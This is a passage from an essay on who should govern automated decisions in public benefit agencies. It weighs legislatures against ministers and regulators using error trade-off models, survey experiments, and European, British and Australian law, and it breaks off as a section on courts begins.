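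It seems fair to say that an agency that automates a judgment with a model has made a rule, and that this rule is harder to debate than a number because no one can read it. A defender of the agency could reply that the legislature wrote the standard and the model only applies it, as a newly trained official would. This is partly right, since agencies give officials guidance and training too. But 60 trained officials still have 60 readings of the standard, and a refused claimant who applies again may get a different one, whereas the model replaces those readings with one. The model's answers may also vary between runs on the same file, but this makes the rule less precise without giving anyone discretion, because nobody is weighing anything.

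A system that only ranks files for inspection makes a different kind of rule. In the Dutch tax system, pre-set risk rules select roughly one in ten returns to go to an official, who has discretion over those returns but does not choose them. If the benefits agency ranked its claims by risk, had officials inspect the top 5,000 and paid the others, no machine would refuse anybody, but there would still be a rule about who faces scrutiny. The analysts who choose the risk factors would set the order, and the manager who decides how many inspectors to hire would set the cut-off.

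Selection can change outcomes even when inspectors are fair. Suppose the north and south each have 10,000 claimants, and 5% of claims in each region are invalid. The system sends inspectors 20% of the northern claims and 5% of the southern ones, and within each region it picks no better than chance. Inspectors who catch every invalid claim they see will refuse 100 people in the north and 25 in the south. If the analysts then use those refusals to update the ranking, the north will look even riskier. The selection rule does not decide entitlement, however, so an eligible claimant whom the system wrongly flags should still get the money, although probably late.

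When officials may override a system, whether it makes a rule depends on how they use that power. The court case about the policy statement offers a rough yardstick, because the agency there followed its statement in 292 of 300 cases, or about 97%. If officials accept the system's recommendations that often, and mainly because the system made them, the system's threshold is the rule and its designers are the rule-makers. Agreement alone does not prove this, because the system might be right. The agency could find out by putting some deliberately wrong recommendations into practice files and counting how many its officials reject. It has reason to check, because Citron found that staff in three states had approved large numbers of incorrect decisions.

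If officials do reject bad recommendations, they share the discretion with the designers. A manager also makes part of the rule by approving a form on which accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of reasons.

The people who make these rules therefore include more than programmers. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, describe automated decision-making as a process that starts when an organisation commissions a system and continues through the choice of data, the testing and the use of the results. Their definition includes systems that only give information to an official. When so many people each make part of a rule, they can easily all fail to notice that they are making one.

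### The rules officials already follow

One objection is that officials followed unwritten rules long before computers. Lipsky argued that the routines of street-level bureaucrats effectively become public policy. Dutch grant officials gave women students less because they could supposedly sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. No legislature approved these rules, and nobody outside the office could comment on them. On this view, automation only makes an existing rule visible, and the agency can then test it and remove the worst parts.

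The objection is right that automation does not always bring rules into a place that had none, since a habit that a whole department shares can be as general as a line of code. It is also right that software is easier to test than officials are. An agency can run a system on 10,000 old files and compare the results for men and women, but few agencies could ask all their officials to decide the same 10,000 files.

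Automation makes a rule visible only if somebody keeps it readable and publishes it. Zouridis and colleagues report that the decision rules in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems were virtually untraceable. Even the information technology experts could not separate them from the rest of the software, which had grown over many years. Texas refused a request to release the data model of its benefits system, and the state's attorney general upheld the refusal.

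Automation does not always end officials' discretion, either. Zouridis and colleagues cite earlier Dutch research that found that officials in automated agencies still had room for interpretation, but that the technology concealed it. In Colorado, staff entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. In such an agency, the way staff enter data amounts to a second set of rules alongside those in the code.

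Informal rules are also looser. If a manager lets officials know they should refuse about 40% of claims, some will comply and others will quietly ignore it, and even a strict official may make an exception for someone in obvious need. A threshold applies to everyone. This protects claimants from officials' prejudices, which Bovens and Zouridis consider a real gain, but they also think a decision that ignores a person's circumstances can be arbitrary because it is too rigid.

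Automation also changes when the choice arises. Officials' habits can form without anyone deciding on them, but someone has to configure an automated system before it can refuse its first claim. At that point the choice between A and B is still open, and the agency could ask a minister, a regulator or the legislature which mistakes the public would rather bear. If officials were already following a rule that nobody had approved, that seems to be a reason to ask.

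## What expertise, legitimacy and speed mean here

The benefits agency could ask a minister, a regulator or the legislature to choose between thresholds A and B. Scherer's comparison suggests choosing among these institutions by their expertise, legitimacy and speed. Each term covers several qualities, and an institution can have some without the others, so the agency may have expertise in one sense and lack it in another.

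### Three kinds of expertise

Expertise here means knowledge that makes a decision about automation more likely to achieve its aim. To make this decision, the agency needs knowledge of AI systems, the programme and the law governing it, and the lives of the people affected.

Someone who knows AI systems can predict how one will behave. An engineer can estimate how error rates will change if the agency moves the threshold or installs a new version of the model, and can design a test to check the estimate.

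An experienced benefits official knows the programme and its law, including how tribunals have interpreted "substantially limits", what doctors tend to leave out of their letters and which refusals fail on appeal. An engineer without this knowledge might build a system from ten years of decisions and not realise that a tribunal has since ruled many of them too strict.

Claimants know things that may not be in the files. A person whose illness comes and goes may fill in the form on a good day and write that he can walk to the shops. He knows how easily that happens, and what a wrongful refusal does to a household in its second month without money. People who give up after a refusal leave no further record.

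Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, came close to testing whether a thoughtful outsider could fill this gap by imagination. They asked 1,462 people in the UK, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, whether a public servant or an AI program should handle a claim, on a scale from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some participants had to guess how the other group would answer, and earned 3p for each guess within five points of that group's average.

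Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to use the AI by an average of 4.2 points out of 100. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by only 0.9 points, which may be chance. The researchers found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had previously claimed another benefit, knew a current claimant or expected to claim soon. The 4.2-point gap is small, and opinions about AI are only part of what claimants know. But payment and personal acquaintance did not close the gap, so a legislator who once claimed a benefit is probably a poor substitute for asking current claimants.

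### Three sources of legitimacy

An institution's decision is legitimate if the institution is entitled to decide for people who disagree. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, separate this entitlement from the public's belief in it, which surveys measure and this section calls acceptance. People can be wrong about an institution, as they were about the energy company Enron before its misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day, computers seem objective and companies often keep their systems secret.

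Legitimacy can come from election. Voters choose the members of a legislature and can remove them. When the legislature delegates a power to an agency, the agency gains some of this legitimacy, but only for that power.

Legitimacy can also come from fair procedure and reasons. For a claimant, that means notice, a chance to put her side, reasons she can follow and a review by someone who can change the result. Judges, many of whom never face an election, rely mainly on this source. Abiri thinks an agency can meet much of the demand for reasons even when nobody can fully explain a particular output. It could publish stable principles on what the system is for and what it will not do, send a short, plain-language letter with each serious decision, and offer a predictable way to contest the outcome.

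Finally, an institution can appeal to good results, such as correct payments, short queues and low costs. Scholars dispute whether results confer legitimacy. Stone and Mittelstadt imagine a careful investor whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would manage the friend's money better, but that does not entitle him to manage it. They count accuracy and efficiency among the tests of how power is exercised. These tests don't settle who should have it. They accept, however, that results can justify using power that lacks legitimacy. South Africa's apartheid government was illegitimate, but it was still right to enforce the law against murder.

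The analogy fits public benefits imperfectly. The friend is already entitled to run his own finances, but a claimant cannot award herself a benefit, so some institution has to decide. If either a legislature or a regulator could be given the authority, the one likely to make fewer mistakes seems to have a better claim. Good results can help to choose between such candidates, but a supplier would not be entitled to set the threshold merely because it would set it well.

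### What makes people accept automated decisions

Dong and colleagues also measured how much accuracy people would give up for speed. In their American study, 987 people, representative of the population by age, sex and ethnicity, read that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim. The AI was one to six weeks faster but wrongly rejected 5% to 30% more claims. Participants answering for themselves rated all 36 combinations of speed and error, and on average each week saved made up for 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections. In the UK study, where public servants took four weeks, each week saved made up for 5 points.

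If a point means one in every hundred valid claims, the American rate would let the benefits agency wrongly refuse 1,440 more of its 60,000 entitled claimants each year for every week it saved, and the British rate would let it refuse 3,000 more. Participants may have had a smaller increase in mind, because "5% more false rejections" can also mean 105 mistakes instead of 100.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by just under six points on the 100-point scale in each country. In a third experiment, Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An agency that defends automation by saying that claimants hate waiting may be relying on what other people think claimants want.

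Those participants had little information beyond speed and accuracy. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, studied control by giving 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of tax administration, welfare decisions and bail assessments, carried out either by officials or with AI. A description of AI's benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also strengthened people's sense that the country was losing control over important decisions, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale.

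Other participants read about the same benefits along with one of three warnings: that the government could come to depend on AI, that nobody could easily see how the AI reached its decisions, or that people might be unable to challenge them. Each warning raised the sense of lost control from 4.14, the level for officials, to about 5.4, and lowered trust below the level for officials. The description of officials' work included no matching warning about prejudice or delay, so some of the drop in trust may be a reaction to bad news of any kind. The three warnings had similar effects, so it is hard to say that people care much more about one problem than another.

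Acceptance also depends on who uses the system. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, found that several studies link trust in AI to trust in the institution that deploys it. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, by Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, reports a survey experiment that described police use of AI to 4,200 American adults. The descriptions differed in whether the agency was a local sheriff or the FBI, and in whether it had the necessary resources and skills. People clearly preferred the sheriff, but the agency's competence to use the tool made no detectable difference. Public support for an institution is therefore weak evidence of its expertise.

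Opinions can change as well. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) summarises an experiment with more than 1,500 workers in which having an algorithm as a boss had little effect on their views about AI in government decisions, while factual information about AI shifted them. A survey taken before a scheme starts may not predict what people will think once newspapers have reported the scheme's mistakes.

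### Whether better AI weakens the case for human judgment

Suppose the agency's next system wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims, and its officials wrongly refuse 6%. Out of 60,000 valid claims a year, the system would wrongly refuse 1,200 people and the officials 3,600. Anyone who wants officials to keep deciding has to explain what the additional 2,400 people get in return for their lost income. If officials are there only to prevent mistakes, the case for them weakens whenever the systems improve. It may even become a case against them, because reviewers' interventions sometimes make automated decisions less accurate.

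People may value a human decision, or a right of appeal, for reasons other than correcting errors. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Their experiment concerned private employers, so it bears only indirectly on public decisions. Each of 1,919 American job seekers made eight choices between two hiring systems. The systems differed in whether a human made the decision, the share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, a human alternative from the start, human review after a rejection and an independent audit for bias.

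Offering an appeal raised the chance that someone chose a system by about 16 percentage points on average, and the effect was about the same at a 30% error rate as at 10%. If people wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, the effect should have been larger at the higher rate. The effects of the human alternative and the audit were also about the same at both rates. Involving a human in the decision raised the chance by 27 points, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5.

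Each error rate described the hiring system as a whole, so it is hard to explain a preference for human involvement by an expectation of fewer mistakes, although participants may not have believed the stated rates. They may also have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors, so the results could understate their wish for correction. No system in the experiment came close to perfect, and people might care less about having a human decide if the machine were wrong once in a thousand cases.

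Other evidence suggests that accuracy matters more. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, studied UK permit applications and found that people tended to accept AI more when humans were more involved. But in the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, James says that cost and accuracy seemed to influence respondents more than having a human in the loop. In the UK study of Universal Credit, telling people that a claimant could appeal to a public servant made no significant difference to how they traded speed against accuracy. A parking permit matters less than a job or a disability benefit, which may partly explain why the findings differ. When the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as public servants, the British participants still slightly preferred the humans,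 at 45.4 on the 100-point scale.

Whatever people turn out to prefer, improvement in AI strengthens any claim to legitimacy that rests on good results. It does not affect claims that rest on election, because a more accurate system has no more of a mandate than a less accurate one. But the argument from election is about who permits the automation, so it does not require a human to decide each case. A legislature could vote for automatic refusals, and the scheme would have democratic authority with no official involved.

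Stone and Mittelstadt add that authority does not automatically carry over when a system changes who holds power. Their example is COMPAS, which scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave its maker, Northpointe, some influence over whether courts detained people before trial. They argue that this new influence needed authorisation, however well the tool predicted.

Better AI has a mixed effect on fair procedure. A language model can write a clearer letter than a hurried official, explain it at any hour and answer questions in the claimant's own language. It might also take an objection into account and change the result. If so, there is less reason for a human to carry out some of these steps, though the claimant still needs the steps themselves. But claimants may also want to know that someone will answer for the outcome, and a letter does not assure them of that. The letter's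 reasons are also of little use if they do not match what led the system to refuse.

Improvement also does not settle the value of *w*, the weight given to a wrongful refusal relative to a wrongful payment. Stone and Mittelstadt find the same difficulty in systems that predict reoffending, where a court must weigh detaining people who would not have reoffended against releasing people who will. They expect reasonable people to disagree, because the answer depends on contested judgements about how prison affects families, jobs and mental health.

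### Speed and the cost of waiting

Speed covers two durations and a risk. The time to a first rule runs from when someone asks for a rule until it applies to claims. The time to revise runs from the discovery of a fault until the correction takes effect. The risk is that an institution acting quickly will settle on a bad rule before anyone understands the system.

An institution that makes a rule quickly may still be slow to revise it. A minister, for example, might issue an instruction in a month and then leave it unchanged for ten years because nobody has the job of reviewing it. Revision matters especially when a new version of the model can change a rule's effect.

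The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* concedes that democratic responses are often "confused, incomplete, regressive, tardy, or even evasive", but sees no reason to give up on them. Waiting still has a cost, and a simple model shows how to count it. Let *T* be the number of months until a rule applies and *H* the number of months counted altogether. Let *h*₀ be the number of wrongful refusals a month before the rule and *h*₁ the number after it. Then:

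total wrongful refusals = *T* × *h*₀ + (*H* − *T*) × *h*₁

Suppose that, with no rule, the agency's system wrongly refuses 500 people a month, or one in ten of its 60,000 valid claims a year. A statute would take 24 months and cut the number to 200. A directive would take 4 months but, being a weaker measure, would cut it only to 300. These figures are invented, and real timetables vary a good deal. Over 60 months they give:

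| | Before any rule | Under the directive | Under the statute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60 × 500 = 30,000 | | | 30,000 |
| Statute only | 24 × 500 = 12,000 | | 36 × 200 = 7,200 | 19,200 |
| Directive only | 4 × 500 = 2,000 | 56 × 300 = 16,800 | | 18,800 |
| Directive, then statute | 4 × 500 = 2,000 | 20 × 300 = 6,000 | 36 × 200 = 7,200 | 15,200 |

Using both the directive and the statute is best here, because the directive protects people while the legislature works. If the agency can have only one, the directive is better because it prevents 400 more wrongful refusals, but that result depends heavily on the choice of *H*. By month 24 the directive has prevented 4,000 wrongful refusals. The statute then prevents 100 more a month than the directive would, so it catches up at month 64 and does better over any longer period. A minister who expects an election within five years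 therefore has a reason to prefer a short *H*, while a claimant with a lifelong condition has a reason to prefer a long one.

The directive's small lead also depends on its first version being right. Suppose that version makes things worse, and the agency wrongly refuses 600 people a month until someone corrects it. Each month of delay then adds 300 refusals, so the lead of 400 disappears in about six weeks. If the correction takes a year, the directive's total rises to 22,400, which is worse than waiting for the statute. An institution that acts quickly therefore also needs to revise quickly, or to have good reason to trust its first attempt.

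### What the formula leaves out

The total counts only one kind of harm. It omits invalid claims that the agency pays, and leaving them out in effect sets *w* to infinity. It also omits the months people spend waiting for an answer, and the people who never apply because they fear a false accusation of fraud, a risk that Dong and colleagues raise. A refusal that an official reverses within two weeks counts the same as one that makes someone lose their home. Including these harms would require more terms, each with its own weight, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that the weights will depend on whether claimants or other people choose them.

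The formula also assumes that the directive has no effect on the statute, but a directive might delay the statute by persuading legislators that the problem has been dealt with. On the figures above, the directive prevents 4,000 wrongful refusals while the legislature works, and each month of delay to the statute causes 100 more. If the directive delayed the statute by more than 40 months, the agency's claimants would have been better off without the directive.

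Lock-in can happen inside the agency too. Wuttke and colleagues argue that when governments automate, they may lose the staff who know how to do the work, which makes it hard to go back even if the system performs poorly or the public changes its mind. If a directive allowed automatic refusals in month 4 and the benefits agency had let 50 of its 60 officials go by month 24, it could not obey a statute requiring an official to make every refusal until it had recruited and trained more people. Legislators who knew this might hesitate to pass the statute.

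The formula also leaves out consent. Stone and Mittelstadt say that valid consent must be informed and voluntary. Few claimants could learn enough about the system to make an informed choice, and none could take a claim to a different state. Stone and Mittelstadt add that poorer people usually have the fewest alternatives, so a scheme that relied on consent would be least legitimate for the people who need it most. They are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation instead, in which each citizen has equal influence over the decision.

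Each wrongful refusal adds one to the total, whether the agency acted under a directive the claimant has never heard of or an Act that her representatives debated. Someone who thinks this difference matters has to decide how many extra wrongful refusals it is worth. Over 60 months, choosing the statute alone instead of the directive alone leads to 400 more wrongful refusals.

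## The case for and against legislatures

The argument for giving this decision to a legislature is short:

1. How far to automate is a choice of values.
2. Elected bodies have the best claim to make choices of values.
3. So an elected body should decide how far to automate.

Deciding how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment is a value judgment, but people's views on automation often depend on facts as well. Someone may oppose automated refusals only because they expect machines to make more mistakes than officials, and good test results would change their mind. So legislators cannot choose sensibly between thresholds A and B until someone, usually the agency or its supplier, has measured the effects of each.

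The argument also assumes that the legislature will decide how far automation may go. By 2024, Australian Acts contained 46 provisions that let a computer make decisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a Sydney research institute's submission to a Senate committee. Parliament added them one Act at a time, many without safeguards, and never passed a general rule.

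### What an election authorises

Voters choose between whole programmes, and few know what each party thinks about automated benefit decisions. Even fully informed voters can elect a party that most of them disagree with on this issue. Suppose the Blue party would let the benefits agency refuse claims by machine and the Red party would not, and each voter backs the party they agree with on at least two of three issues. Blue can win even if most voters oppose machine refusals, because some of those opponents agree with Blue on the other two issues.

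| Share of voters | Prefer on taxes | Prefer on hospitals | Prefer on automated refusals | Vote for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| 20% | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |
| 20% | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| 40% | Red | Red | Red | Red |

A party, Blue, could win 60% of the vote even though 60% of voters prefer its rival Red's policy on each of the three election issues, which are automated refusals, taxes and hospitals. Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. If Blue then legislates for automated refusals, its members can point to their election but not to public support for the policy.

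Public opinion on automated decisions can be lopsided without changing how people vote. In one Australian constituency, more than 80% of the people an MP surveyed were uncomfortable with government using automated systems to make decisions about them, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). The respondents were not a random sample, and they may still choose a candidate based on other issues, such as taxes. Claimants have a stronger reason to vote on automated decisions, but 100,000 of them would make up only 0.5% of an electorate of 20 million.

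All this weakens the legislature's claim, but it does not help the other institutions much, because any mandate ministers and regulators have comes from the same elections and is even vaguer. The argument from election therefore still favors the legislature over them, though it overstates how much voters have agreed to.

### When ministers control the votes

In Britain and Australia the government normally has a majority in the lower house, so the ministers who run the agencies control most of the votes there on what the agencies may do.

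Australia's dispute over aged care shows the effect. Since November 2025, the Integrated Assessment Tool has helped set how much support older people receive at home. The national audit office (ANAO) describes it in *Aged care single assessment system* as a rules-based algorithm that sorts people into funding levels. Human assessors could not change its result. In July 2026 the Senate, where the governing Labor party has no majority, passed a bill to restore human override. Labor voted against the bill and had enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives, according to Brown's *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*.

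The bill did not become law, but the minister partly gave way by promising reviews in extenuating circumstances. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reported that the government expects the review route to open in January 2027, about 14 months after the tool came into use. An upper house that the government does not control can therefore force a concession even when it cannot change the law. The minister told parliament that the tool contained no AI, so a statute limited to AI would not have covered it.

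The same government used parliament to widen automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme. Its 2026 bill let the head of the scheme's agency arrange for computer programs to exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed this. The House added a duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The department's summary of the Senate's later amendments, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), lists none on automation.

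In August 2026 the Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 12, after the government made a deal with the opposition. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, reported that the government had announced 63 changes only hours before the final vote. Few senators can have considered them properly. Plan Partners, a company that manages participants' funding, says in *NDIS Bill 2026 passes into law* that people will still be able to have a person review automated decisions.

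Because of party control, a vote in parliament may add little to a decision the minister has already made, but it usually adds some publicity. The government had to print its bill, a committee took evidence, and members voted on the record. Brennan and colleagues could object to the clause on discretion because they could read it in May, three months before it passed. An agency, by contrast, can change a threshold without having to disclose it.

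### The tests in the statutes

Legislatures have mostly regulated full automation, where the system decides alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Fieldfisher's *Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the version that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has given explicit consent, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

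A benefits agency has no contract with its claimants, and people who need the money can hardly refuse consent. The agency's realistic route to automating decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR is therefore a law that authorises it. For public bodies, Article 22 leaves the question to legislatures more than it bans automation.

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act does this more directly. Section 35a, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an agency issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. One such provision, in Gesetze Bayern's *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically if they involve no discretion or margin of judgement. Section 35a remains in force, but tax and social security have their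 own provisions.

The condition depends on the legal character of the decision, so it remains stable as AI improves, but it can also keep out a system that does better than officials. It is also less strict than it looks. German courts recognise a margin of judgement only in special cases, such as marking an examination, and otherwise decide for themselves what a vague term means. A test like "substantially limits" might therefore involve no such margin, in which case a legislature could let a machine apply it.

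Britain has moved towards permitting automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, and Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a shift from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the part of the Act headed *Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The parallel rules for law enforcement, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a legal effect as significant only if it is adverse.

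Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C has entitled people who receive such a decision to information about it, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, Article 22B also requires the benefits agency to have either explicit consent or a legal basis together with a substantial public interest. These articles do not define how much human involvement counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

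Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Article 22C's safeguards stop where meaningful human involvement starts, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. Oddly, a claimant gets four safeguards if the agency's system refuses her claim on its own, but none if an official considers the file for ten minutes and then accepts the system's recommendation. She could still appeal to a tribunal, and officials have a common-law duty to make reasonable inquiries, but an agency can escape the statutory duties by adding people to the process.

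Australia's rules may also cover decisions that are only partly automated. From 10 December 2026, organisations may have to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions, even where a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*. This disclosure is a weak safeguard, however, and few claimants will read it.

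Kate Chaney, the independent MP who ran the survey, introduced a broader measure on 7 September 2026. Her Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill would forbid federal agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions, according to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require a risk assessment before automation, an explanation for the person affected and a human override for high-risk uses. It would also create a public register and let the Commonwealth Ombudsman audit systems. The bill had its second-reading speech on the day it was introduced but has not advanced since, and it is unlikely to do so without the government's support.

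The Australian Government announced its own plan on 20 July 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). It promised that the Attorney-General would lead work to "develop a framework" for automated decisions in federal agencies (Australian Government, *AI Consumer safety priorities*). It has not said whether the framework will be a statute. One minister spoke of a clear code of practice across the public service (The Nightly, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*), which could leave agencies freer than an Act would.

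### How long a statute takes

The EU's AI Act is the largest test of legislative speed so far. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as those public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, days before that date, an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

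If the new date holds, a benefit claimant will therefore have waited 79 months from the proposal for the duties to apply. In the invented agency's case, a statute that took 24 months overtook a quicker but weaker directive at month 64. A statute that took 79 months would not overtake it until month 229, after 19 years.

The comparison is a little unfair because the AI Act covers companies as well as public bodies, in 27 countries, and its bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025. Lawmakers also meant to give organisations two years to prepare. National parliaments can be quicker. The British bill took about 15 months from its introduction until the new articles applied, although an earlier bill on the same subject had lapsed at the 2024 election.

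Legislatures seem to move fastest when the executive wants the change. European lawmakers took about eight months to postpone the high-risk duties. The Australian government began promoting its disability insurance changes in April 2026, and parliament passed them in August. By contrast, in July 2023 a royal commission found that Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare debts, was unlawful, and recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted the public from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). Three years after the recommendation, it promised to develop a framework. These are only a few cases, and a law that creates new duties is harder to write than one that delays them. But they suggest that how soon a first rule is made depends on who wants it as well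 as on parliamentary procedure.

### Whether a human in the loop helps

Legislators who distrust a system but want its savings tend to compromise by letting the system recommend and a person decide. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 documents that take some version of this approach, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress an official's discretion to disagree, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful" precisely.

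The compromise works only if officials can tell when the system is wrong, and Green found that most of the research suggests they cannot. Studies going back to the 1990s describe automation bias, the tendency to check less carefully once a system has given an answer. People then miss problems the system did not flag, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. In a London trial of live facial recognition, police officers judged the computer's matches correct at three times the real rate. Police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a match that was plainly wrong.

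Other officials often disagree with the system, but in ways that Green considers harmful. In several American jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised the number in detention. This may partly reflect different values, since a judge who fears a new crime more than a needless detention will detain more people without misreading the score. But different values cannot easily explain why judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

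The evidence is mixed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff using a tool to screen reports of child neglect overrode many of its errors. Green's studies date from 2021 or earlier and mostly concern risk scores and image matching, but a current model can give an official written reasons for each recommendation. Those reasons might expose a mistake or make a wrong answer more convincing.

Even careful human review can increase the total number of errors. Under threshold B, the benefits agency's system refuses 42,000 claims a year, of which 38,400 are invalid and 3,600 are valid. Suppose officials review every refusal and reverse half of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. They correct 1,800 wrongful refusals but create 1,920 wrongful payments, so total errors rise by 120. Because right refusals outnumber wrong ones by about 10.7 to 1, review reduces total errors only if officials are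 more than about 10.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong refusal as a right one. Someone who thinks a wrongful refusal is twice as bad as a wrongful payment can accept half that ratio.

The requirement gets harder to meet as the system improves. If the system wrongly refuses only 2% of valid claims and wrongly pays 3% of invalid ones, it makes 38,800 right refusals and 1,200 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong refusals rises to about 32. A statutory duty of human review that helps claimants this year could add errors after the next upgrade, and it would remain in force until the legislature amended it.

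Reviewers do better when they have something the system lacked, such as a new letter from a consultant. This favours giving people a right to contest decisions rather than having an official routinely sign every file. Twelve of the laws Green examined include a right to human intervention after an automated decision. But claimants have to ask for it, and many lack the time or knowledge. By July 2026, more than 1,000 people had sought a review of an Australian aged care assessment. The minister put the number of assessments in the first half of the year at about 250,000, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate backs call to scrap aged care assessment tool*. Review requests were therefore about 0.4% of assessments, although the two figures cover slightly different periods and the limits on changing a result probably discouraged some people from asking.

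Legislators might reply that they require a human for reasons other than accuracy. The experiment with American job seekers suggests that many people value human involvement even when they know the error rate. Green's review doesn't refute this, but it does challenge laws that present human oversight as protection against mistakes. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act called oversight, along with other measures, "strictly necessary" to reduce risks to safety and fundamental rights. Green found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight works, and that policy documents that did cite research usually expressed doubts about whether it does. Requiring oversight can also do harm, because it makes a poor system look safe and lets the agency and its supplier blame the official who signed.

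### Delegation, general standards and expiry dates

A defender of legislatures can accept most of these criticisms and reply that legislators need not do the technical work. Legislators can decide the question of values in general terms, delegate the details and set a date on which the law expires.

General wording in a law lasts longer than technical wording. "Meaningful human involvement" can apply to a risk score or a language model without amendment. But someone has to decide what the phrase means, and in Britain the first to do so will be the regulator, which is consulting on guidance. If the regulator decides that ten minutes with a file is enough, it will have settled much of what Parliament seemed to have decided.

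Delegation makes the same difficulty worse, because ministers choose whom to propose as the delegate. The Australian disability insurance bill, as introduced, let the minister add to the kinds of decision that a computer may make. Brennan and colleagues asked parliament to remove this power, or at least to bar the minister from using it for decisions that involve discretion or evaluative judgement. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) warns in its drafting guidance that parliamentary scrutiny committees generally expect the Act itself to identify the decisions a computer may make. A legislature could instead delegate to a body that does not run the scheme, such as the single AI regulator that a UK parliamentary committee has called for. Or it could require public approval of each system, as Green proposes.

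Expiry dates deal with the other weakness, that a legislature may pass a law and forget it. The Australian Act already uses them for its transitional rules, which end automatically after 12 months. Its other provisions are subject only to an independent review in 2029. The topics listed for the review include access, outcomes and rights of appeal but not automation, and the permissions continue whatever the report finds.

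The effect of an expiry date depends on which part of the law expires. If the benefits agency's safeguards lapse after three years and the legislature is too busy to renew them, claimants lose protection. If the permission to refuse claims by machine lapses instead, officials go back to deciding claims unless a majority votes to renew it. A government with a majority could still renew the permission quickly, but its members would have to vote for it in public and answer for three years of error rates. The statute would also have to make the agency keep enough trained staff to resume the work.

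## The case for and against courts

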